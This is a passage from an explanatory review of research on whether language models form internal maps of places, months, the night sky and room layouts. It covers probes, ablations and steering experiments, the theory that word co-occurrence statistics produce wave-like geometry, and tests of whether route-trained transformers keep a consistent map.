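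They then set two space neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero, one at a time, while the model predicted Wikipedia text, and list the ten contexts in which each change worsened the prediction most. Zeroing one neuron raised the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right word) by 1.97 for "Europe" in a sentence that describes Mount Etna as among the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. If the logarithm is the usual natural one, "Europe" became about seven times less likely. Zeroing the other neuron most affected codes in a climate classification, one of which became about eight times less likely.

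These examples are the worst cases from a large collection of text, and the paper doesn't give the average effect of zeroing these neurons or compare it with the effect of zeroing others. A neuron that helps to predict "Europe" might instead label a region, and one that helps with climate codes and temperatures might track climate, which varies with latitude. A stronger test sets a neuron to a range of values and checks whether the answer changes to match. Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test only on a time neuron, with nine random neurons for comparison. Changing the time neuron changed the decade in which the model placed a song, a film and a book.

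Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closer to moving a city on the map. They used two smaller models, GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion), which fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it. They compared the distances between countries in GPT-Neo's hidden states with the real distances. The rank correlation was about 0.2 (1 would mean an identical order), which they do not consider robust. Probes worked better, and neural-network probes clearly beat linear ones, unlike in Llama-2.

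The team then used a probe to edit the hidden state of a city name in many small steps, moving the probe's reading towards the city's true location or away from it. They also trained a classifier to name the city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. The classifier became more accurate after edits towards the true location and less accurate after edits away from it, while random noise had no effect. When they moved Tokyo to the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer. Because the researchers trained the classifier separately, this shows that the edit affects the last layer, but not that GPT-Neo uses it for its own predictions.

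Researchers edited the twelfth layer of GPT-Neo while the model completed sentences of the form "[city] is located in the country of". Accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points after 80 steps towards the true location, and fell by about 50 points, to nearly zero, after 80 steps away from it. The model's score for the right country rose by 0.0118 on average in the first case and fell by 9.25 in the second. These scores are logarithms, so if the other scores stay the same, the rise multiplies the odds of the right country by 1.01 and the fall divides them by about 10,000.

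Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-Neo was already close to the best it could do, so better coordinates could help little. But it was getting about half of the countries wrong. If it worked out the country from the coordinates, correcting them should have fixed more of these errors. The collapse is also hard to interpret, because any large enough edit can ruin a prediction and the team reports no random edits of equal size for this experiment.

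Williams treats the study as an example of the right kind of test because it strengthens or weakens the match between hidden states and the world, then checks the answers. I think the Tokyo edit is its most informative result because the scores changed in a way that fits the edit's content. This suggests that coordinates have a modest influence on which country the model predicts.

### A map of the sky

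In *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026), Berdnikov and Liokumovich look for a map of the night sky, where positions lie on a sphere around the observer. Charts give these positions as two angles, declination and right ascension, which correspond to latitude and longitude. The study covers 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. Berdnikov and Liokumovich put each name into 25 prompts about closeness, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and take the hidden state at the end of each prompt in seven open models of 32 to 235 billion parameters.

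Berdnikov and Liokumovich kept only the eight directions along which the hidden states vary most. From these they predicted each object's position with a linear fit to all the other objects. In the best layers of six of the seven models, R² reached 0.65 to 0.85 and the median error fell to 12° to 21°. Random guessing would give a median error of 90°. A typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so the fit finds the right region of the sky but not the object's exact position.

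In early layers, the signal is weak and spread over many directions. It gets stronger with depth and, in many of the models, moves into the top eight directions. In Mistral Large 2, which has 88 layers, the top four directions between layers 54 and 75 consist mostly of the sphere and one direction that separates stars from constellations.

The map also appears to be a sphere rather than a flat chart. Stars with right ascensions of 359° and 1° can be neighbours in the sky but are at opposite edges of a chart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich checked which coordinates explain the distances between hidden states. The sphere's coordinates did, while right ascension as a flat coordinate contributed nothing and distance from Earth had no consistent effect.

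The objection about country labels also applies to constellations. The fit leaves out one object at a time, so the fit used to predict Rigel includes Betelgeuse and Orion. This is an easier test than leaving out a whole country. But eight directions cannot hold 88 independent labels, so the labels themselves would have to be arranged somewhat like the sky.

This sky map depends heavily on the prompt. With generic prompts, such as "the age of X is estimated to be", the signal was close to zero in the top eight directions. It was weak even in the top 32, and faded in later layers. In Llama-2, by contrast, asking for the location made no difference. The two studies aren't fully comparable, because Gurnee and Tegmark took the hidden state at the end of the name and let the probe use every direction in it. A sky map could still exist in weaker directions when the prompt isn't about closeness.

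A model could also produce a rough sphere by memorising only which objects are near which, without storing any positions. At the end of "the closest constellation to X is", the model has to predict the next word from the hidden state. Two stars with the same neighbours require the same predictions, so their hidden states should be similar. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open where the geometry comes from and whether closeness in text explains it.

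The study also leaves open whether the sphere contributes to any of the models' answers, because it contains no interventions. When asked directly for coordinates and allowed to reason first, the models placed most of the stars and other single objects within 1° of the truth. Even gpt-oss-120b, the one model with hardly any decodable sphere, did so for over 70% of objects. A map with errors of 12° or more can't be the source of such accurate answers.

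### Questions that a map would answer

A model that answers from a map should make the errors that map would produce, and its answers should agree with one another. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools or written reasoning. Given a pair of coordinates, the models named the right country in 59% to 97% of cases, the right province or state in 26% to 73%, and the right city in 1% to 23%.

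Shifting the coordinates by up to about a kilometre made little difference. Truong and colleagues take this as a sign of real geographic understanding rather than memorised strings. I'm not convinced, because a one-kilometre shift changes the latitude by less than 0.01°. The leading digits usually stay the same, and a model could have memorised which leading digits belong to which country.

Models placed Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, apparently because Canada is north of the United States, but Portland is farther north, at 45.5° against 43.7°. Weighted country labels would produce exactly this mistake. When the prompt included both cities' coordinates, accuracy on questions of this type rose from 70% to 100%. The whole test had 22 questions, so these percentages are based on only a few items. Truong and colleagues did not examine hidden states, so they can't tell whether the models represented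 the two cities in the wrong order or represented them correctly and answered from something else.

Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, tested the answers and hidden states of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using questions about direction, distance and borders between local districts in the UK. Most questions had a reversed version. For example, if Prescot is west of Todmorden, it can't also be east of it. A model that subtracts one longitude from the other will get both questions right or both wrong. The models had moderate accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but often failed to get both questions in a yes-or-no pair right. A tendency to answer "yes" could cause this. Yet in most of the models, apart from the Mistral family, a linear classifier could read the relation from the hidden states, and it worked for other regions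 too. The hidden states often contained the information even though the answers were unreliable, which is hard to reconcile with a model using an internal map every time it answers a question about places.

*Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) is a rare attempt to trace how a model produces a geographic answer. The team gave Gemma 2 2B the names of 249 UK towns in sentences such as "Leeds is a place located two hundred miles from the city of". They then replaced part of the model's activity with activity from the same sentence with "near" in place of the distance. Replacing the early layers' activity at the number word had the strongest effect on which city the model predicted. At "miles" and "from", the effect was weaker and more diffuse, and it was mostly larger when the stated distance was in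 the hundreds of miles. This shows that the model responds to the stated number. The team doesn't claim to have established whether the model then uses that number to search for a city at that distance, and describes the results as preliminary.

Models seem to have much less information about locations within a single city. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three recent open models to describe spots in Los Angeles and London from their coordinates. Two did worse than descriptions picked at random from the same collection of Airbnb listings, and the third did only slightly better. The team then trained the models on listings from some parts of each city. The models reproduced descriptions of spots in the training data best when coordinates were written as text, but they did better in areas withheld from training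 when the text was replaced with a vector designed to be similar for nearby locations. A model can evidently learn descriptions for many coordinates without inferring what lies between them.

### Small models trained on a known map

Researchers have more control over what a small transformer learns about the world when they train it from scratch. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) studies one that models routes through Manhattan. A linear probe recovered the latitude and longitude of intersections excluded from its training with an R² of 0.988. The same probe reached 0.534 and 0.474 on an untrained copy of the model, so a score of about 0.5 is possible before the model learns anything. The paper states that it does not show the model using these coordinates. Its evidence that the model uses spatial information concerns a separate structure, a "goal compass".

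In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) tested whether one map serves several purposes. He gave transformers seven kinds of problem about 5,075 real cities under code names, such as finding a distance, an angle or the area of a triangle. The models never received coordinates. After training on all seven, a map of the world was visible in the leading directions of the hidden states without a probe.

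Park then invented 100 cities on an Atlantis in the middle of the Atlantic, and trained the model further on one kind of problem involving them. Distances to known cities determine where a new city is, so a model that adds the city to a shared map should be able to solve the other kinds of problem too. The model improved on all the other kinds when Park introduced Atlantis through angles, but when he introduced it through distances, the model could use the new cities only for distances. The distance result falls short of Yetman's standard, by which a map of Toronto should help with any journey in the city. Park suspects either that the map is fragmented or that further training fails to make the right changes to it, in which case the original map could still be sound.

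Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, provide the clearest evidence that a correct map can improve a transformer's answers. They used nearly the same set of cities and a new problem, finding the angle between two lines that each connect two cities. In each training problem, all four cities came either from the Americas or from the rest of the world, while the test problems mixed the two groups. Without help, models got 17% of the mixed problems right to within 10°. When Yang and Park added a vector computed from each city's true coordinates to the residual stream, throughout training and testing, the figure rose to 90%. Shuffling the coordinates among the cities still gave each city a consistent label, but the figure stayed at 17%, so the improvement came from the geometry.

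The maps that models formed themselves were less dependable than a correct map given to a small transformer from outside. Yang and Park trained 278 models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their data. The models did almost equally well in their initial training, but after the same further training they solved between 7% and 50% of the mixed problems. Fifteen reached 30%. Linear probe scores from before the further training partly predicted which ones would, since 7 of the 15 had scores in the top tenth. But about 20 other models in that tenth failed to reach 30%, even though their maps were among the easiest to decode.

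## Why text alone produces map-like geometry

Park's transformers could form a map because he computed their training problems from real coordinates. Llama-2 learned from ordinary text, which rarely states a place's latitude, but texts about neighbouring places share vocabulary. Articles about Oslo and Bergen both mention fjords, kroner and the Norwegian parliament, which most articles about Rome don't. Simple counts of which words occur together therefore contain geographical information before any neural network processes them.

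### Maps from word counts

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, estimated the relative locations of the 50 largest cities in the United States from newspaper texts. They used latent semantic analysis, an early method of computing word vectors from counts, to score the similarity of every pair of cities. They then used multidimensional scaling to arrange the cities as points, with similar cities close together. The positions of the points correlated with the cities' real longitudes and latitudes. A simpler method, based on how often city names appeared together, gave the same result.

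Gatti (2022) points out in *Spatial representations without spatial computations* that the method behind this map couldn't distinguish latitude from longitude, or a map from one with north and south reversed. The method used only similarities, and turning a map upside down or reflecting it leaves all the distances between cities unchanged. A probe avoids this problem because researchers train it on real coordinates, so if it places Europe the right way up, the orientation may come from that training.

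*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* found that the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 encoded only limited geographic information, with larger models doing best. It suggested that models could infer geography from indirect co-occurrence, such as when two towns never share a sentence but both appear with "fjord". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, notes that these transformers predicted city coordinates no better than static word vectors did.

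### From distances to waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why word counts produce such orderly shapes. They start from a table M with a row and a column for every word. The entry for words i and j is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if words were scattered at random. The entry is 0 if the pair occurs together as often as expected by chance, 1 if three times as often, and −2 if never. Word2vec, a popular method for learning static word vectors, in effect fits vectors so that their dot products match M as closely as possible, building them from M's eigenvectors.

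An eigenvector is a list of numbers that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table. Multiplying each row's entries by the matching numbers in the list and adding up the products gives row totals that equal the list times a constant, called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of every word's vector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues therefore affect the words' positions most.

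Karkada and colleagues then assume a symmetry: the entry for two words depends only on the distance between the things they name. January and February, for example, should have the same entry as November and December. Here is a made-up case in which the entries halve with every month of separation:

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in M | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

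December and January are one month apart, because the calendar wraps round. Number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and give month m the value cos(30°m), a wave that completes one cycle in a year. In the row for month m, the months d steps later and d steps earlier have the same entry, and their values in the wave add up to

cos(30°(m + d)) + cos(30°(m − d)) = 2 cos(30°d) cos(30°m)

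Each such pair contributes a multiple of cos(30°m), which is month m's own value. The whole row therefore adds up to that value times

λ₁ = 1.6 + 2(0.8 × 0.866 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.866) − 0.025 ≈ 3.17

This multiplier is the same in all twelve rows, so the wave is an eigenvector. Any matrix whose entries depend only on separation has the same waves as eigenvectors, with or without the halving. The values of the entries determine only the eigenvalues.

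The sine wave with the same period has the same eigenvalue. Together, the two waves give each month a pair of coordinates, (cos(30°m), sin(30°m)), and these twelve points lie on a circle like the hours on a clock. Waves with two cycles a year form a second pair, with an eigenvalue of about 1.58, and those with three cycles have about 0.98. After scaling, the first circle has a radius of √(3.17/6) ≈ 0.73 and the second √(1.58/6) ≈ 0.51. The first four coordinates of some of the months are:

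January: (0.73, 0, 0.51, 0)

February: (0.63, 0.36, 0.26, 0.44)

April: (0, 0.73, −0.51, 0)

July: (−0.73, 0, 0.51, 0)

January and July are opposite each other on the first circle but in the same place on the second. Plotted in three dimensions, the months form a ring that rises at January and July and dips at April and October, like the rim of a Pringles crisp. Researchers had already found this shape in language models.

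Counts from real text come fairly close to the symmetry. Storan, Tolias and Miolane used 17 million words of Wikipedia in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, a follow-up from October 2026. The separation between months alone accounted for 87% of the variation in the months' entries. The four largest eigenvalues were 2.17, 1.59, 0.88 and 0.76, whereas perfect symmetry would make the first two equal and the next two equal. Consecutive months were typically 31° apart on the first circle and 66° on the second, close to the predicted 30° and 60°.

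"May" is also a verb, and it occurs about six times as often as other months. In static vectors, it lies off the circle formed by the other months. Karkada and colleagues found the same distortion in Gemma 2 2B when they gave the model month names by themselves. When the prompt began "The month of the year is", the distortion faded through the layers. This correction isn't possible with a static vector, which is the same in every context.

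### Years, states and linear probes

Years don't wrap round, so their waves don't complete whole numbers of cycles. The slowest wave is low in the early years and high in the late ones, and the next goes down and up again. Plotted against each other, they form an open, horseshoe-like curve. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, a wave of frequency k has a squared amplitude of

a² = 2σ / (1 + σ²k²)

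where σ measures how slowly the co-occurrence falls off. Fast waves are therefore small, and they appear as ripples on the curve. Vectors computed from Wikipedia follow the predicted curves, with kinks around the two world wars, which so many articles discuss that the symmetry is weaker there. Gemma's hidden states also show something the theory doesn't cover. The model reads years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have unusually similar states.

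It may seem odd that a linear probe can read a coordinate from waves, but a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For positions x between −1 and 1,

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The first wave alone accounts for 61% of the variation in x, and the first five for 89%. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of such waves, so it can find latitude even if the model has no direction reserved for it. Karkada and colleagues prove that the probe's error shrinks as it gets access to more waves, although more slowly on a two-dimensional map than along a line. Their proof covers evenly spaced words whose positions wrap round, and their experiments with calendar years confirm the predicted rate.

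American states aren't evenly spaced, so the team numerically computed the eigenvectors of a simulated table in which each entry for a pair of the 48 contiguous states depended only on the distance between their centres. The strongest patterns in the table varied slowly across the map, and static vectors and Gemma's hidden states showed broadly similar patterns. The comparison was made by eye, and the team left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which mostly separated two-token names, like "New York", from one-token names.

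### Removing the months from each other's company

To test whether the circle of months simply reflects sentences that list or compare months, Karkada and colleagues set every entry for a pair of months in the table M to 0, as if months occurred together only by chance. Their paper's abstract instead describes removing all sentences in which two months occur together. After editing the table, the team computed vectors of 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the team left "May" out when finding the circle).

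This is possible because other words also carry information about the seasons. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. If M contains many such seasonal words, the yearly wave appears in all of their entries, and its eigenvalue grows with the number of these words. Changing the 144 entries for pairs of months then makes little difference. The team checked this with a much smaller table that contained only the months and ten strongly seasonal words. The circle reappeared even though the entries for pairs of months were still 0. It did not reappear when the team replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which aren't seasonal.

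By the same reasoning, the vectors of two cities can reflect the distance between them even if the cities never appear in the same sentence. To find which words could be responsible, Barenholtz measured how similar thousands of common words were to place names in different parts of the world. Names of eastern places were more similar to words in British spelling, such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places were more similar to "ucla" and "purdue", which are American universities. Names of southern places were more similar to "dengue" and "madagascar". Some of these similarities correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of the words is a coordinate. The northern words included "theorem" and "xerox", which Barenholtz doesn't try to interpret.

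### The night sky as a harder case

The months have a symmetry, because moving every month one place along leaves the separations between them unchanged. Storan and colleagues extend the theory to other symmetries, including those of musical chords and the sphere. For example, rotating the sky leaves the angle between any two stars the same. If co-occurrence depends only on this angle, the eigenvectors are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on the surface of a ball.

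The first three blocks of spherical harmonics contain three, five and seven patterns. The patterns in the first block are the three coordinates of a point on the sphere, so plotting them reproduces the sphere. Each pattern in the second block has the same value at opposite points of the sky, much as January and July coincide on the months' second circle. The theory therefore predicts more structure than the sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich found.

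Storan and colleagues looked for this structure in the hidden states that those two had released. In Mistral Large 2, the four strongest directions consist mainly of the first block and the next four mainly of the second, after which the third begins to appear. The extra direction in the first group separates stars from constellations. Five of the seven models have a similar sequence. Mixtral is borderline, and gpt-oss-120b has little of the structure.

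The harmonics follow whenever the dot products between hidden states depend only on angle, however the model came to have such states, so they do not by themselves show that the sphere comes from word counts. To look for evidence of that origin, the study selected four books, totaling 131,000 words, from a set of 24 old astronomy books. In these four, objects close together in the sky tended to be mentioned together. Vectors computed from these books placed 39 objects roughly on the celestial sphere. The average cosine similarity with their true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 when the positions were shuffled and 0.92 for Mistral Large 2.

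Selecting books by how well co-occurrence matches the sky makes their vectors more likely to match it too. Storan and colleagues argue that the criterion doesn't guarantee a sphere, and that the weaker match could be due to the small amount of text. In simulations that treated the books' pattern as exact, the vectors matched the sky about as well as Mistral's hidden states do once there was 32 to 64 times as much text (4 to 8 million words). A large model's training data could easily include that much stargazing prose.

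However, the transformer will also have read a great deal of other text. The 17 million words of Wikipedia that gave clear results for the months of the year contained no detectable sky pattern, partly because many star names, such as "Peacock" and "Mimosa", have other meanings. Static vectors trained on all this text would mix these meanings together. The models' sphere depended heavily on prompts about closeness, so it seems the transformer must first use context to pick out the astronomical meaning. If so, word statistics can explain the sphere only together with the processing that selects the relevant statistics.

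### How much of the world map static vectors reproduce

As a control, Barenholtz reran Gurnee and Tegmark's world-map experiment on static word vectors, with the same places, train-test split, and type of linear probe.

He represented a place by averaging the vectors of the words in its name. The vector for "Lake Victoria" is the average of "lake" and "victoria", so it also reflects text about the queen and the Australian state. For a fairer comparison, he added entity vectors, which are also static but each represent a single Wikipedia article. The entity vector for Lake Victoria reflects both the words around links to that article and the other articles it is linked with.

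The comparison uses one set of 6,690 test places whose names are covered by GloVe, one of the collections of word vectors, and another of 5,984 places that have an entity vector. Paired figures in the table are for latitude and longitude. "Order within countries" is the correlation between true and predicted positions after subtracting each country's average from both.

| Input to the probe | Places | R² | Order within countries | Median error |
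|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 6,690 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | |
| Word2Vec, words averaged | 6,690 | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.08 / 0.06 | |
| Llama-2-7B, before the first layer | 6,690 | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.10 / 0.05 | |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 6,690 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | |
| True country only, no probe | 6,690 | 0.96 / 0.97 | none | |
| Entity vectors | 5,984 | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
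| Pythia-2.8B, layer 24 | 5,984 | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 5,984 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Averaged word vectors account for about half of the variation in coordinates. Llama-2 does no better before its first layer, when it has only the starting vector of the name's last token. Its layers then raise R² by more than 0.3, so processing context also contributes to the map.

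Entity vectors close most of this gap. They match Pythia-2.8B on R², but their median error is about twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few predictions on the wrong continent can offset many that are nearly right. Llama-2 is better on both measures, and half of its predictions fall within 758 km of the true location.

The row for the true country makes all the R² values look less impressive. For that row, Barenholtz used no language model and predicted each place's position as the average position of the other places in the same country. He also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the model's average prediction for that country. This discarded everything the probe had found about positions inside countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The world-map score therefore mostly measures whether a place is put in the right country, as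 in the example of the eight cities and their country labels.

The theory of waves would also predict a coarse map. The strongest waves vary slowly, so they hardly distinguish two towns in the same small country, and the faster waves that could are weaker. A model with a blurred but continuous map could therefore get a similar score to a model with country labels.

Llama-2's hidden states seem to contain more detail than its weak ordering within countries suggests. A probe trained on the whole world can reduce its error most by getting countries right. Barenholtz removed from the hidden states everything that a linear map could predict from the country and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53, up from 0.35 and 0.23. Removing whatever the GloVe vectors could still predict lowered these figures only to 0.46 and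 0.39, so a large part of the detail could not be predicted linearly from averaged word vectors.

Barenholtz didn't rerun the experiment on places in the United States, where country labels can't distinguish one place from another, so it is unclear how much of Llama-2's score on those places comes from recognising which state each one is in.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested probes on countries left out of training. Barenholtz left out whole continents instead, and all the representations failed this harder test. Barenholtz trained the probe on four continents at a time, used it to predict locations on the fifth, and pooled the predictions for all five. An R² below zero means that the predictions are worse than predicting the average position for every place. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, GloVe −0.52 and −0.89, and entity vectors −0.03 and −0.68. When the Americas were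 left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was over 150°.

This counts against the idea that hidden states contain latitude and longitude directions that work everywhere, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of map. If a model represented places on a globe, longitude would not correspond to any straight direction, and a probe fitted to Africa, Asia, Europe and Oceania could be far off in the Americas.

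The comparison between entity vectors and Llama-2 isn't entirely fair. Each entity vector is already matched to a place, whereas Llama-2 has to infer the place from its name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the list of places. All the methods do better on places that have an entity vector. Llama-2 scored 0.89 and 0.90 on these places but 0.70 and 0.71 on the rest. On the other hand, averaging words ignores their order and probably understates what word statistics can do. Llama-2-7B was the largest model tested, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. Barenholtz presents the entity vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations between words can reproduce most of the probe's performance once the place has been identified.

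### What an origin in word statistics settles

According to the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the statistics of text themselves produce a coherent arrangement. Gurnee and Tegmark had asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or coherent representations of the world, and under this theory the two possibilities are compatible. Text has this structure partly because the world does. For example, people write about Oslo and Bergen in similar terms because the two cities share a country, a climate and a coastline.

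A map's origin in word statistics therefore isn't evidence that a model doesn't use it. People could navigate by an atlas compiled entirely from travellers' letters. Claude also learned its curve for character counts from text, and changing the count changed where the model broke the line. Similarly, a model with a circle of months could answer "What is five months after November?" by rotating 150° around it. Whether a particular model does so depends on what its later layers do with the circle.

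For the same reason, the geometry isn't evidence that a model uses the map. Static word vectors also contain a rough map of the world, but they have no later layers and produce no answers, so nothing in them could be using it. Evidence of use has to come from causal experiments, which Barenholtz leaves out of his comparison. For maps of real places, the most informative of these is still Chen and colleagues' attempt to shift a model's representation of Tokyo's location to that of Buenos Aires.

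Barenholtz also suggests tests in which a place's described location conflicts with the associations of its name. Suppose a prompt introduces a town called New Marseille on the coast of Norway. The average of the vectors for "new" and "marseille" is the same whatever the prompt says, so a probe would still predict the same position from it. If the position predicted from a transformer's hidden state moved towards Norway, the model would have used the description to locate the town.

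## Layouts assembled from descriptions: rooms, grids and streets

A model asked where Oslo is has already trained on thousands of texts that mention the city. But when a user describes her kitchen table, the model has only her description and must infer any spatial relations she leaves out.

Suppose a prompt contains "The cup is left of the plate. The fork is above the cup." Put the plate at (0, 0) and treat each relation as one step, so that "left of" is (−1, 0) and "above" is (0, 1). Adding these offsets gives the other objects their positions:

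cup: (0, 0) + (−1, 0) = (−1, 0)

fork: (−1, 0) + (0, 1) = (−1, 1)

The prompt doesn't give the fork's position relative to the plate, but subtracting the plate's position from the fork's gives (−1, 1), so the fork is above the plate and to its left. If the cup is instead a steps from the plate and the fork is b steps from the cup, the difference is (−a, b), which is still up and to the left for any positive a and b.

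The distances matter once the prompt adds "The spoon is right of the fork." If every distance is one step, the spoon is at (0, 1), directly above the plate. If the spoon is c steps from the fork, it is at (c − a, b), which could be to the left or right of the plate depending on whether c is smaller or larger than a. A system that gives every object one pair of coordinates has to choose a position for the spoon, as does a person drawing the table, but a list of the three statements doesn't specify which side of the plate the spoon is on.

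A model could also place the fork without coordinates by applying a rule to the first two statements. Correct answers don't show which method it uses, so researchers have looked for the offsets inside models.

### Directions for "left" and "above"

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. They combined 61 household objects and six relations into sentences such as "The cup is above the table", and took the hidden state at the last word. Linear probes identified the relation from this state almost perfectly. This is weak evidence that the model encodes a layout, because each sentence states the relation, and a probe could succeed by detecting that "above" occurred a few tokens earlier.

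The arrangement of the relations is more informative. If the model works with offsets, the vector for "above and to the right" should resemble the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". The team averaged the hidden states for each relation and tested this on four diagonals. Within the few directions that best separate the relations, the sums differed from the combined vectors by 6° on average. In the full hidden states they differed by 67°, so the sum accounts for only about 16% of the combined vector's squared length. Offsets therefore add up closely in a small part of the hidden state, but the sum doesn't account for most of the state for a combined relation. When the team included "in front of" and "behind", errors in the small part reached 34°.

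The team also asked the model where the object was and added these directions to its hidden state just before it answered. In 100 attempts per relation, the model gave the intended answer every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 times for "right", 62 times for "in front" and 5 times for "behind".

So most of the directions affect answers, but a direction that only makes the word "above" more likely would produce the same result. A better test would shift the cup to the right of the plate and then ask where the plate is relative to the cup. The model should answer "left" if the edit has moved the cup, but "right" if it has only made the word "right" more likely.

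### The same grid in six formats

Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, had Llama 3 models steer an agent to a goal on a 5×5 grid, one move at a time. He described the same positions in six formats, two giving coordinates, two laying out the grid in symbols or words, and two using prose. The largest model, with 90 billion parameters, reached the goal in 98% of trials with JSON coordinates. The 8-billion-parameter model reached it in 66% with JSON but only 30% with the grid of symbols, its best format without coordinates.

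People would probably find the grid of symbols easiest because they can see where the goal is. A transformer receives the grid as a sequence of tokens and has to infer which symbols are above which others. With coordinates, it only needs to compare two x values and two y values, so it can succeed while assembling very little of the layout.

Martorell then searched the 8-billion-parameter model for units (single numbers in its layers' activity) that tracked the agent's position. In each format used to describe the grid, hundreds or thousands of units per layer responded to particular squares. No unit responded to the same square in all six formats, so he found nothing like a place cell that works across formats. However, 448 units tracked the agent's x coordinate in every format, 258 tracked its y coordinate, and 373 tracked whether it was at the edge.

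The model's performance hardly seems to depend on these units, although they look like a shared coordinate system. With JSON, the model succeeded in 59% of trials when intact and 62% after Martorell silenced the position units. It succeeded in 55% after he silenced another 286 units, which predicted in every format whether a move would bring the agent closer to the goal. He couldn't test the JSON-specific units in the same way, because those that predicted good moves made up about 60% of the model's units, and without them it no longer produced coherent actions.

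### Correct relations without a consistent layout

A model can answer most questions about a scene correctly without having one layout behind its answers. Return to the table, with all steps of length one, and suppose a model gives these three answers:

from the plate to the fork: (−1, 1)

from the fork to the spoon: (1, 0)

from the spoon to the plate: (−1, −1)

The first two answers are correct and the third is nearly right, but together they add up to (−1, 0). Going from the plate to the fork, then to the spoon and back to the plate would end one step to the left of the start, which is impossible however the table is arranged. A model can give such answers if it works out each one separately, from nearby words or familiar associations. If it computes them all from one set of positions, the offsets around any closed loop must add up to zero, even if the positions are wrong.

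In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed related tests for transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, represented as a network of 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and the compass directions of the moves between them. One model was trained on the shortest routes between the endpoints of taxi rides, a second on routes varied to mimic the effects of traffic, and a third on random walks.

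Researchers had usually tested such models by checking whether the next move was legal. Vafa and colleagues show that a program can do well on this test without keeping any record of the board. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move on more than 99% of boards.

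Their first test uses two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. A model with a consistent map should allow the same continuations after both. The second test uses routes that lead to different situations and measures how many of the continuations that distinguish them the model gets right. The team also introduced detours by replacing some of the model's moves with random legal ones. All scores below run from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the share of routes that were valid when each move had a 10% chance of being replaced.

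| Training routes | Next move legal | Intersection decoded by a probe | Same situation, same continuations | Different situations distinguished | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Varied | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without detours, at least 96% of each model's routes were valid, and the first model usually found the shortest route. After a detour, the models trained on efficient routes mostly couldn't replan the way a driver with a map can. Yet a probe could usually identify the current intersection from their hidden states.

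The team also reconstructed a street map from the routes that the random-walk model produced. Fitting these routes required streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Random errors can't explain this, because a map made from correct routes with errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real Manhattan.

Still, this model handled 10% detours perfectly, and the first test, on which it scored 0.50, was strict. The team counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave each of its moves a probability above 1%, and a pair of routes failed after a single disagreement. Some of the inconsistency may therefore involve moves that the model would rarely make.

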